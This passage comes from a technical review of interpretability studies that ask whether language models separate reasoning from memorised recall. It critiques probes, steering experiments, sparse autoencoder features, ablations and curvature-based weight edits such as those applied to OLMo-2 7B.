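Matching removed most of the advantage from length, but vocabulary remained a serious problem. The word-frequency classifier (TF-IDF) counts the words in each prompt and gives less weight to words that many prompts share. It ignores word order and doesn't use the language model, yet it misclassified only about 16 of the 400 questions, compared with one for the difference in means.

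Nabi takes that gap as evidence that the activations carry more information than word counts do. They probably do, but the extra information may have nothing to do with reasoning. The word-frequency classifier was trained on about 320 prompts at a time, so the test questions will have included words that were not in its training data. Qwen was trained on an enormous amount of text, so it can identify a mathematics problem from words that none of those prompts contained.

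The early layers provide further evidence that the difference in means detects surface features. Its AUROC was already about 0.992 at the start of the network, almost the same as the word-frequency classifier's. At that depth, the model has had few layers in which to move information from the rest of the prompt to the last token, let alone combine it over several steps. Nabi offers a similar explanation for the early layers. Later layers could still add something more relevant to reasoning, but the scores are already so close to the maximum that this would barely change them.

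The same ceiling weakens an argument for a single direction. Nabi concludes that the distinction in this dataset is approximately one-dimensional because the full probe was no better than one direction, but the full probe had almost no room to be better. Several different directions also work nearly perfectly. Around layer 15, the difference in means and the probe's learned direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.73 (an angle of roughly 43 degrees), and both separated the questions almost without error. Nabi's data therefore show that one direction is enough to tell these questions apart, but not that the model represents the distinction along only one.

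### When the dataset determines the label

Datasets differ in more than length and vocabulary. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined this wider problem for three types of reasoning: deduction from rules, induction from observed cases, and abduction, which means choosing the best explanation. They probed Qwen3-14B on 250 questions of each type, with each type drawn from a different benchmark. At layer 32 of 40, the probe identified the type with 100% accuracy.

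Sahoo and colleagues then used linear regression to remove from the activations whatever was predictable from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

That conclusion is too strong, because each type of reasoning came from only one benchmark. Removing everything that the benchmark predicts also removes everything that the type of reasoning predicts. In the example with two coordinates, this means subtracting (3, 1) from every reasoning question and (−1, 1) from every recall question. Both groups then have a mean of (0, 0), whether the original difference came from vocabulary or from a real difference in computation. The fall to chance was therefore guaranteed, and such data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

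Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, which they interpret to mean that the model reasons in largely the same way for all three. But with several hundred responses, 42.5% is clearly above the 33.3% expected by chance, and similarity to a one-line description is a crude measure of how a model reasons.

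Most of the evidence for a reasoning direction has this problem, because the reasoning and memory questions come from different benchmarks. All GSM8K and MGSM questions are on the reasoning side and all PopQA and C-Eval questions are on the memory side. Nabi's four datasets are divided in the same way. MMLU-Pro is the exception, since its questions share a format and appear on both sides. It is Hong and colleagues' strongest comparison, but it is also the one that depends on the GPT-4o scoring rules.

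### Comparisons within subjects and across languages

Hong and colleagues answer the objection that their direction detects only superficial features by noting that it separates every pairing of their reasoning and memory sets. Chinese multiple-choice questions about the humanities fall on the same side as open-ended English questions, while school mathematics problems in many languages fall on the other. In their plots by subject, physics and history questions that require reasoning also fall in the same region. A direction that detected only English, multiple-choice formatting or physics vocabulary could not produce all of these results, but one that detected numbers or mathematical wording might, because mathematics problems contain numbers in every language.

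*Large Language Models Encode Semantics* (2025) found that six scientific topics were linearly separable in the activations of 11 models, so a direction that separates two sets of questions may be detecting their topics. But the separation grew when prompts called for structured reasoning, even though the surface content stayed the same. Activations evidently depend on the instructions as well as the topic, though they can reflect an instruction to reason even when the model reasons poorly.

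Sam Ramdan makes the strongest claim about separation within a subject. In the paper's abstract, Ramdan reports a direction that separates retrieval from computation across twelve models, from 70 million to 30 billion parameters. The reported AUROC was between 0.996 and 1.000 within single subjects such as physics and geography. The direction also separated reasoning errors from factual errors among wrong answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.951. Ramdan does not explain in the abstract how the questions or errors were labelled. The value of the figures depends on those labels, so the results need independent checking.

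If the figures hold up, topic cannot explain the result, but the presence of numbers still could, because physics questions that require calculation usually contain values and those that require recall usually don't. Ramdan also reports that the direction is nearly orthogonal to correctness, so a question's position along it gives little information about whether the model will answer correctly. This is plausible whether the direction represents the type of question or the method the model is using, since a model can calculate and still get the wrong answer. Question type better explains the results from the smallest models. A model with 70 million parameters can solve very few physics problems, so a direction that works there is more likely to reflect recognising a calculation problem than calculating successfully.

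Another approach is to build recall and reasoning prompts from the same fact. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) ask for the capital of France in one prompt. In the paired prompt, they state that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then ask which continent Paris is in. This keeps the topic constant, but the second prompt has nearly three times as many words, and it contains the answer, so a model could copy "Europe" without making the inference.

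Fartale and colleagues used 60 prompts, including puzzles in which the model must infer the grammar of an unfamiliar language. The experimental set-up describes one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although the abstract mentions three model families. They report that early layers support recall and later layers support reasoning, but their list of consistently specialised layers fits this poorly. Layers 1, 2 and 18 are listed under reasoning, and 15 others, including 17, 19 and 25, under recall. They also found significant differences between the two kinds of prompt in 583 attention heads (74%). Such widespread differences could easily come from prompt length and content, and they do not suggest a small, separate mechanism for reasoning.

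An informal replication on the forum LessWrong, *run time steering can surpass post training reasoning task*, found the same kind of clustering in small models, including Llama-3.2-1B. Some reasoning tasks appeared in the memorisation cluster, which the post attributes to probable contamination. Hong and colleagues suggest something similar for reasoning questions with negative projections. This explanation may be right, but it assumes that the direction measures retrieval, which is the point in dispute. Without independent evidence that the model had seen those questions, unusual wording could equally explain where they fall along the direction.

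A direction that separates kinds of question also does not lead a model to any particular answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a search across 25 tasks for directions that would make a model answer correctly without writing out its reasoning. The search found one for most questions, but it did not work even for other questions of the same task. This is compatible with a shared direction like the one Hong and colleagues describe, because recognising that 36 + 59 calls for addition is different from calculating the sum.

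### The same question in two models

A stronger test would hold the question constant and vary what the model has seen. A researcher could continue training two copies of one model on similar material, include "36 + 59 = 95" for only one of them, and then ask both "What is 36 + 59?". Because the prompts would be identical, their length, words and numbers could not explain a difference in the projections. If the direction tracks retrieval, the question should lie closer to the memory end in the copy that saw the sum, whereas it should have nearly the same position in both copies if the direction tracks the type of question.

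Further training can move all of a model's activations, so the comparison also needs sums that neither copy saw. Suppose 36 + 59 has a projection of 1.2 in the copy that saw it and 2.0 in the other, while the unseen sums average 1.8 and 1.9. The shift due to exposure is

(1.2 − 1.8) − (2.0 − 1.9) = −0.7

and its negative sign means a move towards memory. With many questions, each copy could train on a different half, so that every question is familiar to one copy and new to the other. This resembles the counterfactual measure of memorisation that Zhang and colleagues used, except that the researcher compares projections instead of accuracy. The answers would need checking as well, because a copy that has seen the sum may still calculate it.

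Neither Hong and colleagues nor Nabi ran this test, and Hong and colleagues leave to future work whether their direction also mediates counterfactual memorisation. Nabi's reasoning group includes MATH-500, which a larger related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could partly reproduce from memory. Qwen3-0.6B's activations place almost all of the MATH-500 problems at the reasoning end. If Qwen3-0.6B has also memorised some of them, this would suggest that the direction tracks the type of question. However, the contamination of Qwen2.5-Math-7B does not establish that Qwen3-0.6B is contaminated too.

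*Language models' activations linearly encode training-order recency* is a closer test. It fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B first on one set of entities and then on a second, similar set, with aliases replacing the entities' names. Linear probes on the final model's activations identified which set an entity came from with about 90% accuracy, even for entities not used to train the probes. Since the two sets were otherwise alike, the activations must encode some information about when the model was trained on each entity.

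The model had seen both sets, so this result does not separate retrieval from calculation. It does show a problem with the two-copy test, because a familiar question might shift the activations just by being familiar, even if the model then calculates the answer. Researchers could check for this by training a third copy on "What is 36 + 59?" without the answer, so that the question is familiar but there is no answer to retrieve. They could also plant wrong answers in the training data, such as 12 for 36 + 59. *Reason to Rote*, by Du, Mondorf and colleagues, does this with small models.

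## Evidence from steering and ablating activations

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so testing whether the model uses it requires intervening on the activations. Hong and colleagues hypothesise that a direction controls whether a model reasons or recalls. If they are right, shifting the activations along that direction should change which one the model does.

### Controls for an intervention

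Almost any large disturbance changes a network's output, so a change in the answers is not enough to show that a direction is involved in reasoning. The usual comparison, with random vectors of the same length, is fairly easy to pass because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector is nearly at right angles to most of the directions that later layers use, and so may have little effect. A harder control is a direction that later layers do use but that is unrelated to reasoning, such as the difference in mean activations between polite and rude requests. If that direction raised scores on word problems as much as the proposed reasoning direction did, the improvement would not be evidence of a reasoning direction.

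Researchers also need to measure general damage, for instance by testing how well the steered model still predicts ordinary text. One error spoils a long calculation, so a slightly damaged model may fail at arithmetic but still name capital cities, and this general damage would look like a specific loss of reasoning.

The same steering setting should also apply to every question. Suppose a researcher steers the model towards reasoning for "What is 36 + 59?" and towards memory for "What is the capital of France?", and the model does better on both. Some of the improvement may come from the researcher having sorted the questions for the model. With a single setting, the single-axis account is easier to disprove, because it predicts that the steering that helps with the sum will make the model worse at naming the capital.

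### Steering by question type

Hong and colleagues define two interventions on the difference in means r:

addition: h(new) = h + α r

removal: h(new) = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

In the addition formula, r keeps its full length, so α sets the size of the shift as a fraction of the distance between the two group averages. In the example with two coordinates, where r was (4, 0), an α of 0.05 moves an input from (2, 2) to (2.2, 2). All the results in the paper come from addition, so they show what happens when activity along the direction rises or falls, but not whether a model could still reason with the direction removed.

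They added the vector at one layer, to every token of the question, in the base versions of their four models. They used positive α for the reasoning datasets and negative α for the memory datasets, tried values in steps of 0.05, and kept the one that scored best on validation questions. They write that each dataset came with its own validation set, but GSM8K was published with only training and test sets, and they don't explain which problems they used for tuning. Every prompt except those for PopQA included five or eight example questions, and the models could generate up to 200 tokens.

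The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after steering.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MGSM | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA | C-Eval, humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 28.5 → 34.6 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 45.2 → 47.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 52.1 → 52.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 38.2 → 44.0 |
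| OLMo2-7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 10.1 → 11.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 26.0 → 28.9 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 comparisons and fell in none, which would be very unlikely if steering did nothing. But many of the gains are small. Mistral-7B gained 1.1 points on GSM8K, or about 15 of the 1,319 test problems, and nothing on MGSM.

The large gains are nearly all on MMLU-Pro. Averaged over the four models, accuracy rose by 7.7 points on its reasoning half and 7.8 on its memory half, compared with 1.9 on GSM8K and 1.3 on PopQA. The gain therefore depended more on the benchmark than on whether the questions called for reasoning. Answer format might explain this. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, and a base model presumably gets no credit if it runs past 200 tokens or never names an option. If steering led more answers to name an option within 200 tokens, scores on both halves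 would rise. Counting the answers that fail to do this before and after steering would test the explanation.

GPT-4o's labels determined the sign of α on MMLU-Pro. Hong and colleagues report in the published version of their paper that human ratings of a sample of questions correlated strongly with GPT-4o's scores. This makes the labels more credible, but the steered model still benefits from another model's labels.

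A further experiment in the preprint comes closer to using a single setting, varying the steering strength α on three datasets. As α rose above zero, all four models improved on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. On the memory half of MMLU-Pro, accuracy improved as α fell. Raising α therefore helped mathematics and hurt recall, as the single-axis account predicts. This result also counts against answer format as the whole explanation. However, a direction that only separated mathematics from other subjects should produce the same pattern, since making a history question look more like a word problem is unlikely to help. The preprint reports no comparison with random or unrelated directions, so it is hard to know how much of the effect is specific to r.

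### Altered problems and leaked answers

Hong and colleagues define memorisation as poor generalisation to altered problems, so GSM-Symbolic, which alters problems from GSM8K, is the most direct test of their claim. When they steered the models towards memorisation, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and at an α of −0.05 accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly. They infer that GSM8K had leaked into the training data. If so, the models were answering some GSM8K problems from memory, and steering them towards memorisation did not prevent this.

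The same pattern could arise without any leak. Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, so their arithmetic is probably easier to disrupt. Suppose a model has memorised none of the problems, each problem takes four steps, and steering lowers the accuracy of a step from 98% to 97% on the originals and from 97% to 94% on the new versions. Accuracy then falls from 92.2% to 88.5% on the originals and from 88.5% to 78.1% on the new versions, a drop almost three times as large. GSM-Symbolic also derives from only 100 GSM8K questions, so a comparison with the full GSM8K test set would partly compare different problems.

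Adding random vectors would show whether the new versions are simply more fragile. To test separately for the leak, researchers could repeat the MATH-500 completion test on GSM8K. If the leak explains the result, a model pushed towards memory should still solve the problems it can recite, and only those.

The improvement under positive α is easier to interpret. GSM-Symbolic changes the numbers in GSM8K problems, so stored answers don't help and the gain must have another source. It could be better reasoning, as Hong and colleagues conclude, fewer careless errors, or a more suitable style of answer.

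### Questions the model first got wrong

In a case study, Hong and colleagues selected MMLU-Pro questions for which LLaMA3-8B's activations fell on the opposite side of the boundary from the GPT-4o label. For the 184 of these that the model answered incorrectly, they steered the activations towards the side that matched the label. Accuracy rose from 0 to 0.21, or about 39 questions. They conclude that the model may make such errors because it doesn't sufficiently activate an ability it already has, rather than because it lacks knowledge.

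The starting figure is zero because the test included only questions the model had answered incorrectly, so it could not have fallen. Random guessing among ten options would get about 18 of the 184 right. Thirty-nine is well above that, but guessing is too low a baseline because a model that gives similar probabilities to two plausible options will often switch to the right one when its activations are disturbed. Steering with a random vector of equal length would measure how often this happens. The test also left out the mismatched questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered correctly. If the same steering made 39 of those answers wrong, the net gain would be zero.

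One of their examples asks how fast a sound wave of frequency 4f travels through air if a wave of frequency f travels at speed v. Before steering, the model wrote that the wavelength is a quarter as long and that speed is frequency times wavelength, but then answered v/4. When steered towards memory, it wrote that speed does not depend on frequency and correctly answered v. They classify the first answer as overthinking. But the model's formula also gives v, because 4f times a quarter of the original wavelength is v. The model made a mistake in its reasoning, so the correction does not show that reasoning was the wrong approach.

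### Disabling recall and reasoning separately

Fartale and colleagues tried to disable recall and reasoning separately in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. They identified layers, attention heads and neurons whose activity differed between the two kinds of question, then zeroed or replaced their activations.

| What they disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
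|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Other components, same number | −2% | −2% |

This is a good design. Each ablation affected mainly one ability, which general damage would not explain, and there was a control of equal size. But there were only 30 questions of each kind, so one question is worth 3.3 points and the two large effects correspond to four or five questions each. If an ablation turned four right answers into wrong ones and changed nothing else, an exact two-sided test would give p = 0.125. Five would give p = 0.0625, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. Fartale and colleagues report margins of 3 and 4 points for the two drops, but these come from repeated runs on the same questions, so they do not show how much the results would vary with other questions.

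They also had to choose the components using the same small dataset, so the questions used for choosing and testing probably overlapped. And because the reasoning prompts were longer, a component that helps the model keep track of long prompts could be mistaken for a reasoning component. The result justifies repeating the experiment with several hundred questions of matched length. On its own, it only slightly supports the view that the two abilities are separate, and it does not show how separate they are.

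### Features from sparse autoencoders

A difference in means produces one direction that may mix several properties. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few features chosen from a very large set:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, each z is that feature's strength on the current input, and b is a constant. Training pushes the SAE to reconstruct h accurately while using few features at once. Suppose the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, and it also equals 5 times the third. The SAE would tend to use the third, because that takes one feature instead of two. Researchers hope that each feature found this way corresponds to a single, interpretable property.

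In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for features that trigger written reasoning. They gave six models the same 1,000 GSM8K training questions with two prompts. One asked for the answer without explanation, and the other, a chain-of-thought prompt, told the model to work through steps first. They compared the features active as the model produced its first token, steered the features that differed most one by one, and kept those that reliably improved the results. This left one feature for each Llama model, five for each Qwen model and ten for each Gemma model. Because both prompts contained the same questions, topic and numbers can't explain the difference in active features, though they might explain Hong and colleagues' direction.

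They then strengthened these features only at the first generated token. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in per cent, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Chain of thought | Chain of thought, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 (17) | 73.3 (83) | 79.3 (234) | 84.1 (227) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 (12) | 88.8 (53) | 96.1 (268) | 96.5 (257) |
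| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 (14) | 60.6 (357) | 59.7 (400) | 59.6 (393) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 (32) | 60.0 (141) | 61.1 (421) | 62.5 (422) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 (6) | 74.0 (243) | 78.1 (193) | 82.8 (232) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 (5) | 70.9 (101) | 92.7 (181) | 92.8 (168) |

Steering made the models write out steps even though the prompt told them not to. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed the most likely first tokens from a dollar sign and numbers such as 16 to "Let", a common opening for a worked solution. Steering with the plain difference in means between the two prompts was less reliable. It raised Llama-3.1-8B to 68.4%, but Gemma-3-4B only to 16.2%, and it left Qwen3-4B at 34.6%.

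The Qwen results probably make steering look more effective than it is, because a length limit seems to have cut off many of the chain-of-thought answers. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of 12, and 18.8% were correct, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With a chain-of-thought prompt and a 2,048-token limit, Qwen3-4B scored 92.3% on GSM8K in *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026), compared with 61.1% in He and colleagues' study. The length limit may also explain why steering did not help Qwen on GPQA, which He and colleagues attribute to GPQA's weak reliance on multi-step reasoning. Steering did raise the GPQA score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose answers averaged over 3,500 tokens, from 34.3% to 41.4%.

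He and colleagues also tested whether a model needs these features. They suppressed 25 of them in Qwen3-4B throughout a chain-of-thought response, and accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on a logic task. The GSM8K answers grew from 421 to 479 tokens on average, so some of that loss may come from answers that hit the length limit. This does not explain the drop on the logic task, where answers became shorter. But they compared the suppressed model only with the unmodified one. Suppressing 25 other active features might also have lowered accuracy sharply, so the experiment does not distinguish a loss of reasoning from general damage.

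The strength of the steering is another reason for caution. It increased each feature by 15 to 70 times its average magnitude, far more than the model would normally produce. The feature in Llama-3.1-8B also wasn't always prominent when that model reasoned without steering. Over 200 problems, its peak activity early in the response averaged 0.10 with a chain-of-thought prompt and 0.01 with a direct one. The standard deviation with the chain-of-thought prompt was 0.41, which suggests that a minority of responses accounted for most of the activity. The feature can start written reasoning, but the model may usually start it in other ways.

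### Sensitivity to wording

A feature that is more active during reasoning may only be detecting words that often accompany it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that the sparsity penalty used to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) makes this likely. Suppose that reasoning text always produces a component of size 3 in one direction, because a word like "wait" keeps recurring, and that the rest of the activity is spread over 100 other directions, with 0.3 in each. The two parts are equally large, since √(100 × 0.3²) = 3. A penalty that reduces every coordinate by 0.5, and sets any smaller than 0.5 to zero, shrinks the "wait" component to 2.5 and removes the rest entirely. The SAE then has a clear feature for "wait" and none for the varied activity, even if the varied activity produces the answer.

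They tested this on 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from other text and found the tokens that activated each feature most. They then inserted a few of those tokens into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning passages that activated them, and paraphrased reasoning passages so that the features were no longer active. No feature passed all the tests.

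Ma and colleagues set a strict standard for reasoning features. They classified each feature by its largest response to any of several ways of inserting tokens, and required a single feature to track reasoning however it was phrased. A model could reason well using many features that each cover one kind of step, and none of them would meet this standard. A feature that is sensitive to words may also still have a causal role. For example, a feature that makes a model write "wait" may lead it to check its work, although the checking would then happen elsewhere in the model.

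He and colleagues have some evidence that the feature they studied in Llama-3.1-8B does not respond merely to a step-by-step layout. When they asked the model to restate each problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore" but without calculating anything, the feature was even less active than with a direct prompt. Prompts that asked the model to think carefully or explain its answer activated the feature strongly, although they never mentioned steps. However, the feature may still respond to a request for a worked solution rather than to the model carrying one out. Within each type of prompt, its activity was unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

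The two studies also chose their features differently. Ma and colleagues compared passages of text, while He and colleagues compared prompts and then selected features by their effect on answers. In a small steering study, Ma and colleagues found minimal changes in benchmark scores, so how well a feature separates reasoning text from other text is evidently a poor guide to whether it can change a model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues' insertion test does not require an SAE. Adding a few irrelevant numbers to PopQA questions would show whether numbers alone activate Hong and colleagues' direction.

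### A direction found from correct answers

Dutta and colleagues found a direction that triggers written reasoning, although they were not looking for one. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-12B for short answers to mathematics problems and marked each answer right or wrong. For each attention head, they took the mean activation before the model began to write and computed the difference between problems answered correctly and incorrectly. They then steered along that difference in the eight heads where doing so would most favour the tokens that tend to begin correct answers.

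Steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 66.8% to 83.7%, about the same as the 83.4% it achieved with a chain-of-thought prompt. Unlike the preprint of Hong and colleagues, this study includes controls for direction and location. On 500 harder problems, accuracy was 40.8% without steering and 45.0% with it. Steering random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, and steering the chosen heads in random directions gave 39.7%. Reversing the direction on GSM8K lowered accuracy to 46.8%, from an unsteered 65.0% in that experiment. These results are good evidence that both the direction and the choice of heads matter.

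The direction may largely separate problems on which the model is about to write out steps from those on which it is about to answer at once. Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", and its incorrect ones with a dollar sign. The model had sometimes worked the problem out despite being asked for a short answer, and it was presumably right more often when it did. A direction computed from correct and incorrect answers would then largely reflect this difference, and pushing along it makes the model write steps. The push was again very large, at 15.66 standard deviations for Llama-3.1-8B and 25.53 for Qwen3-4B in one comparison, while natural inputs would seldom go beyond three.

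### Ability or answer style

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so it can only make the model use methods it has already learned. The simplest way to do that is to make the model write more before it answers. If this is the main effect, steering should help little when the prompt already asks for steps. On GSM8K, He and colleagues found that steering changed accuracy by between −0.1 and 4.8 points with a chain-of-thought prompt and raised it by 25 to 66 points with a direct prompt. In one large exception, on the logic task, steering raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy with a chain-of-thought prompt from 50.0% to 80.8%, though without steering that prompt had done worse than a direct one.

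Hong and colleagues report similar gains on GSM8K, between 0.8 and 4.1 points. Their prompts contained example questions, and the sample answers they print include explanations, so their models were probably already writing out steps. The intervention may therefore do something other than make models write out their reasoning, but that has only a modest effect on word problems.

Higher accuracy without longer answers would be better evidence that steering affects internal computation. Dutta and colleagues reran an earlier method, Fractional Reasoning, which steers every layer along a direction computed from contrasting prompts. Gemma4-12B's accuracy on 300 simple word problems rose from 74.7% to 85.6%, or about 33 more correct answers, while its average answer grew only from 3 to 7 tokens. But that growth adds up to 1,200 tokens across the 300 problems, enough for about 25 short written solutions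 of the length that Dutta and colleagues' own method produced. Such solutions could account for most of the improvement. Checking accuracy only on the answers that stayed short would show whether steering also helped the model calculate internally.

A model can also answer directly without recalling the answer. When asked how many ways six girls and two boys can sit in a row if the boys sit together, Qwen3-4B answered 864 at once. With steering, it treated the boys as one unit, multiplied 7! by 2!, and reached the correct answer of 10,080. The 864 is more likely a failed calculation or a guess than a memorised answer. Written steps can help with recall too, as Gekhman and colleagues found when they asked about the kings of Nepal. The SAE features and the correctness direction therefore separate direct answers from step-by-step ones, and either kind can involve reasoning or memory. Only Hong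 and colleagues' intervention contrasts recall with reasoning, and they chose its direction by type of question.

A change of style can still improve generalisation. Dutta and colleagues chose attention heads and steering strengths on GSM8K, then applied them without further tuning to GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 71.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 65.6% to 80.4% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B solved 84.1% of the problems with a chain-of-thought prompt, so it already had a method that worked on most of them, and steering made it use that method more often.

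## Evidence from editing weights

Researchers can remove part of a model's weights, instead of steering its activations, and see what it can no longer do. If recitation depends on weight components that reasoning doesn't need, removing them should stop the model from reciting and leave its reasoning intact.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the AI research company Goodfire removed components of the weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data are public. They used the curvature of the loss to choose which components to remove. Memorisation means verbatim recitation in their language-model experiments and label memorisation in a separate experiment with images.

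### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Merullo and colleagues looked for memorisation in the low-curvature directions because they averaged the curvature over many examples. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, which suggests looking in the high-curvature directions. For example, when a model recites a phone number, a small change to certain weights makes the number wrong and the loss jumps.

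Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and one weight direction matters only for a memorised phone number in one of them. Its curvature is 100 for that example and zero for the other 999, so it averages 0.1. Another direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 1 for every example. The phone number's direction is much sharper for its own example but flatter on average, so removing the flattest directions first would delete the phone number and keep the grammar.

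Average curvature measures how much the model's predictions depend on a component across the whole sample, so it picks out memorised content only to the extent that the model seldom uses that content. A component that performs an unusual kind of deduction would look just as flat as one that stores memorised content if only one example in 1,000 required it, and a component that stores a passage repeated throughout the data might not look flat at all.

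### How the edit works

A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights, and a full table of its curvature would have about two quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues therefore used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two much smaller matrices.

Let a be the vector of activations that enters the weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. A component of W has the form u vᵀ, meaning that it reads the input along the direction v and writes along the direction u. Its curvature is approximately

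average of (u · g)² (v · a)²

so a component has high curvature if many inputs activate it and the loss is sensitive to what it writes. K-FAC treats these two factors as independent and multiplies their separate averages:

average of (u · g)² × average of (v · a)²

Both averages can be computed from two matrices, G = average of g gᵀ and A = average of a aᵀ. The eigenvectors of A are perpendicular directions in the space of inputs, and each eigenvalue is the average squared activation along its direction. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G describe the gradients in the same way. Pairing every eigenvector of G with every eigenvector of A gives a complete set of components for W, and the curvature of each component is the product of its two eigenvalues.

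To make the edit, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and recorded a and g. They computed the gradients for tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, so this step needed no labels. They then rewrote the matrix as a weighted sum of components,

W = Σ cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, where cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

ranked the components by curvature, kept the highest until they reached a chosen share of the total, and set the other coefficients to zero.

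For example, if G has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 3 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Keeping 60% of the total (12) retains one component, and keeping 80% (16) retains two. If the four components have coefficients 5, 2, 1 and 6, both settings delete the last component because it has the lowest curvature, even though its coefficient is the largest. Truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), a common way of compressing matrices, instead keeps the components that contribute most to the matrix itself, without using the data.

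Merullo and colleagues edited two of the MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers, and kept 60% of the curvature.

### Recitation after the edit

They tested the edited model on 500 memorised passages from its training data. The model received 64 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 48 exactly. A second set contained 512 historical quotations, and the model had to supply the last eight tokens of each. They also measured perplexity on ordinary text, where a value of 19 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among 19 tokens.

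They compared their edit with SVD and with BalancedSubnet, an existing method that uses a set of known memorised passages to learn which individual weights to switch off.

| OLMo-2 7B | Passages recited exactly | Quotations completed exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

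The curvature edit nearly eliminated exact recitation, including of quotations that were not used to choose its settings. But one wrong token ends a recitation, so almost any damage to a model will reduce recitation. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), for example, removing attention heads from GPT-2-XL at random left fewer memorised sequences than removing carefully chosen heads did (330 compared with 473), but it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.08 to 146.82. Less recitation is therefore evidence of separation only if the model still works otherwise.

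By that standard the curvature edit did fairly well, though it raised perplexity by 20%, which is a significant loss of fluency. Removing random components until perplexity reached the same level, 22.84, would show how much recitation is lost from that amount of damage alone.

SVD ignores the loss, yet in the larger model it suppressed recitation about as well as the curvature edit, with slightly lower perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest components of a matrix may happen to line up with its high-curvature directions, but did not test this directly. In the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, the curvature edit worked better on the quotations. The model completed 27.7% of them after that edit, compared with 39.6% after SVD. For the larger model, the edits show that recitation depends on components the model can partly do without, but they don't show that curvature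 is the best way to find them.

The curvature edit also left the passages partly in the weights. In a stress test that changed the prompt's position, the average exact match after the edit grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed any memory, and they expect that further training could bring memorised text back.

The researchers chose which layers to edit by testing many combinations on passages they knew the model had memorised, rather than by using curvature. The final tests used different passages, so this doesn't invalidate the results, but the method needs some labelled examples of memorisation.

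### What else the model lost

Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited model on other tasks. Its performance was 95–106% of the original on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions that came with a text containing the answer, 74–86% on factual questions without such a text, and 66–74% on mathematics. The table gives some individual scores, in per cent.

| Task | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
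|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| TriviaQA with an article | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| TriviaQA without an article | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
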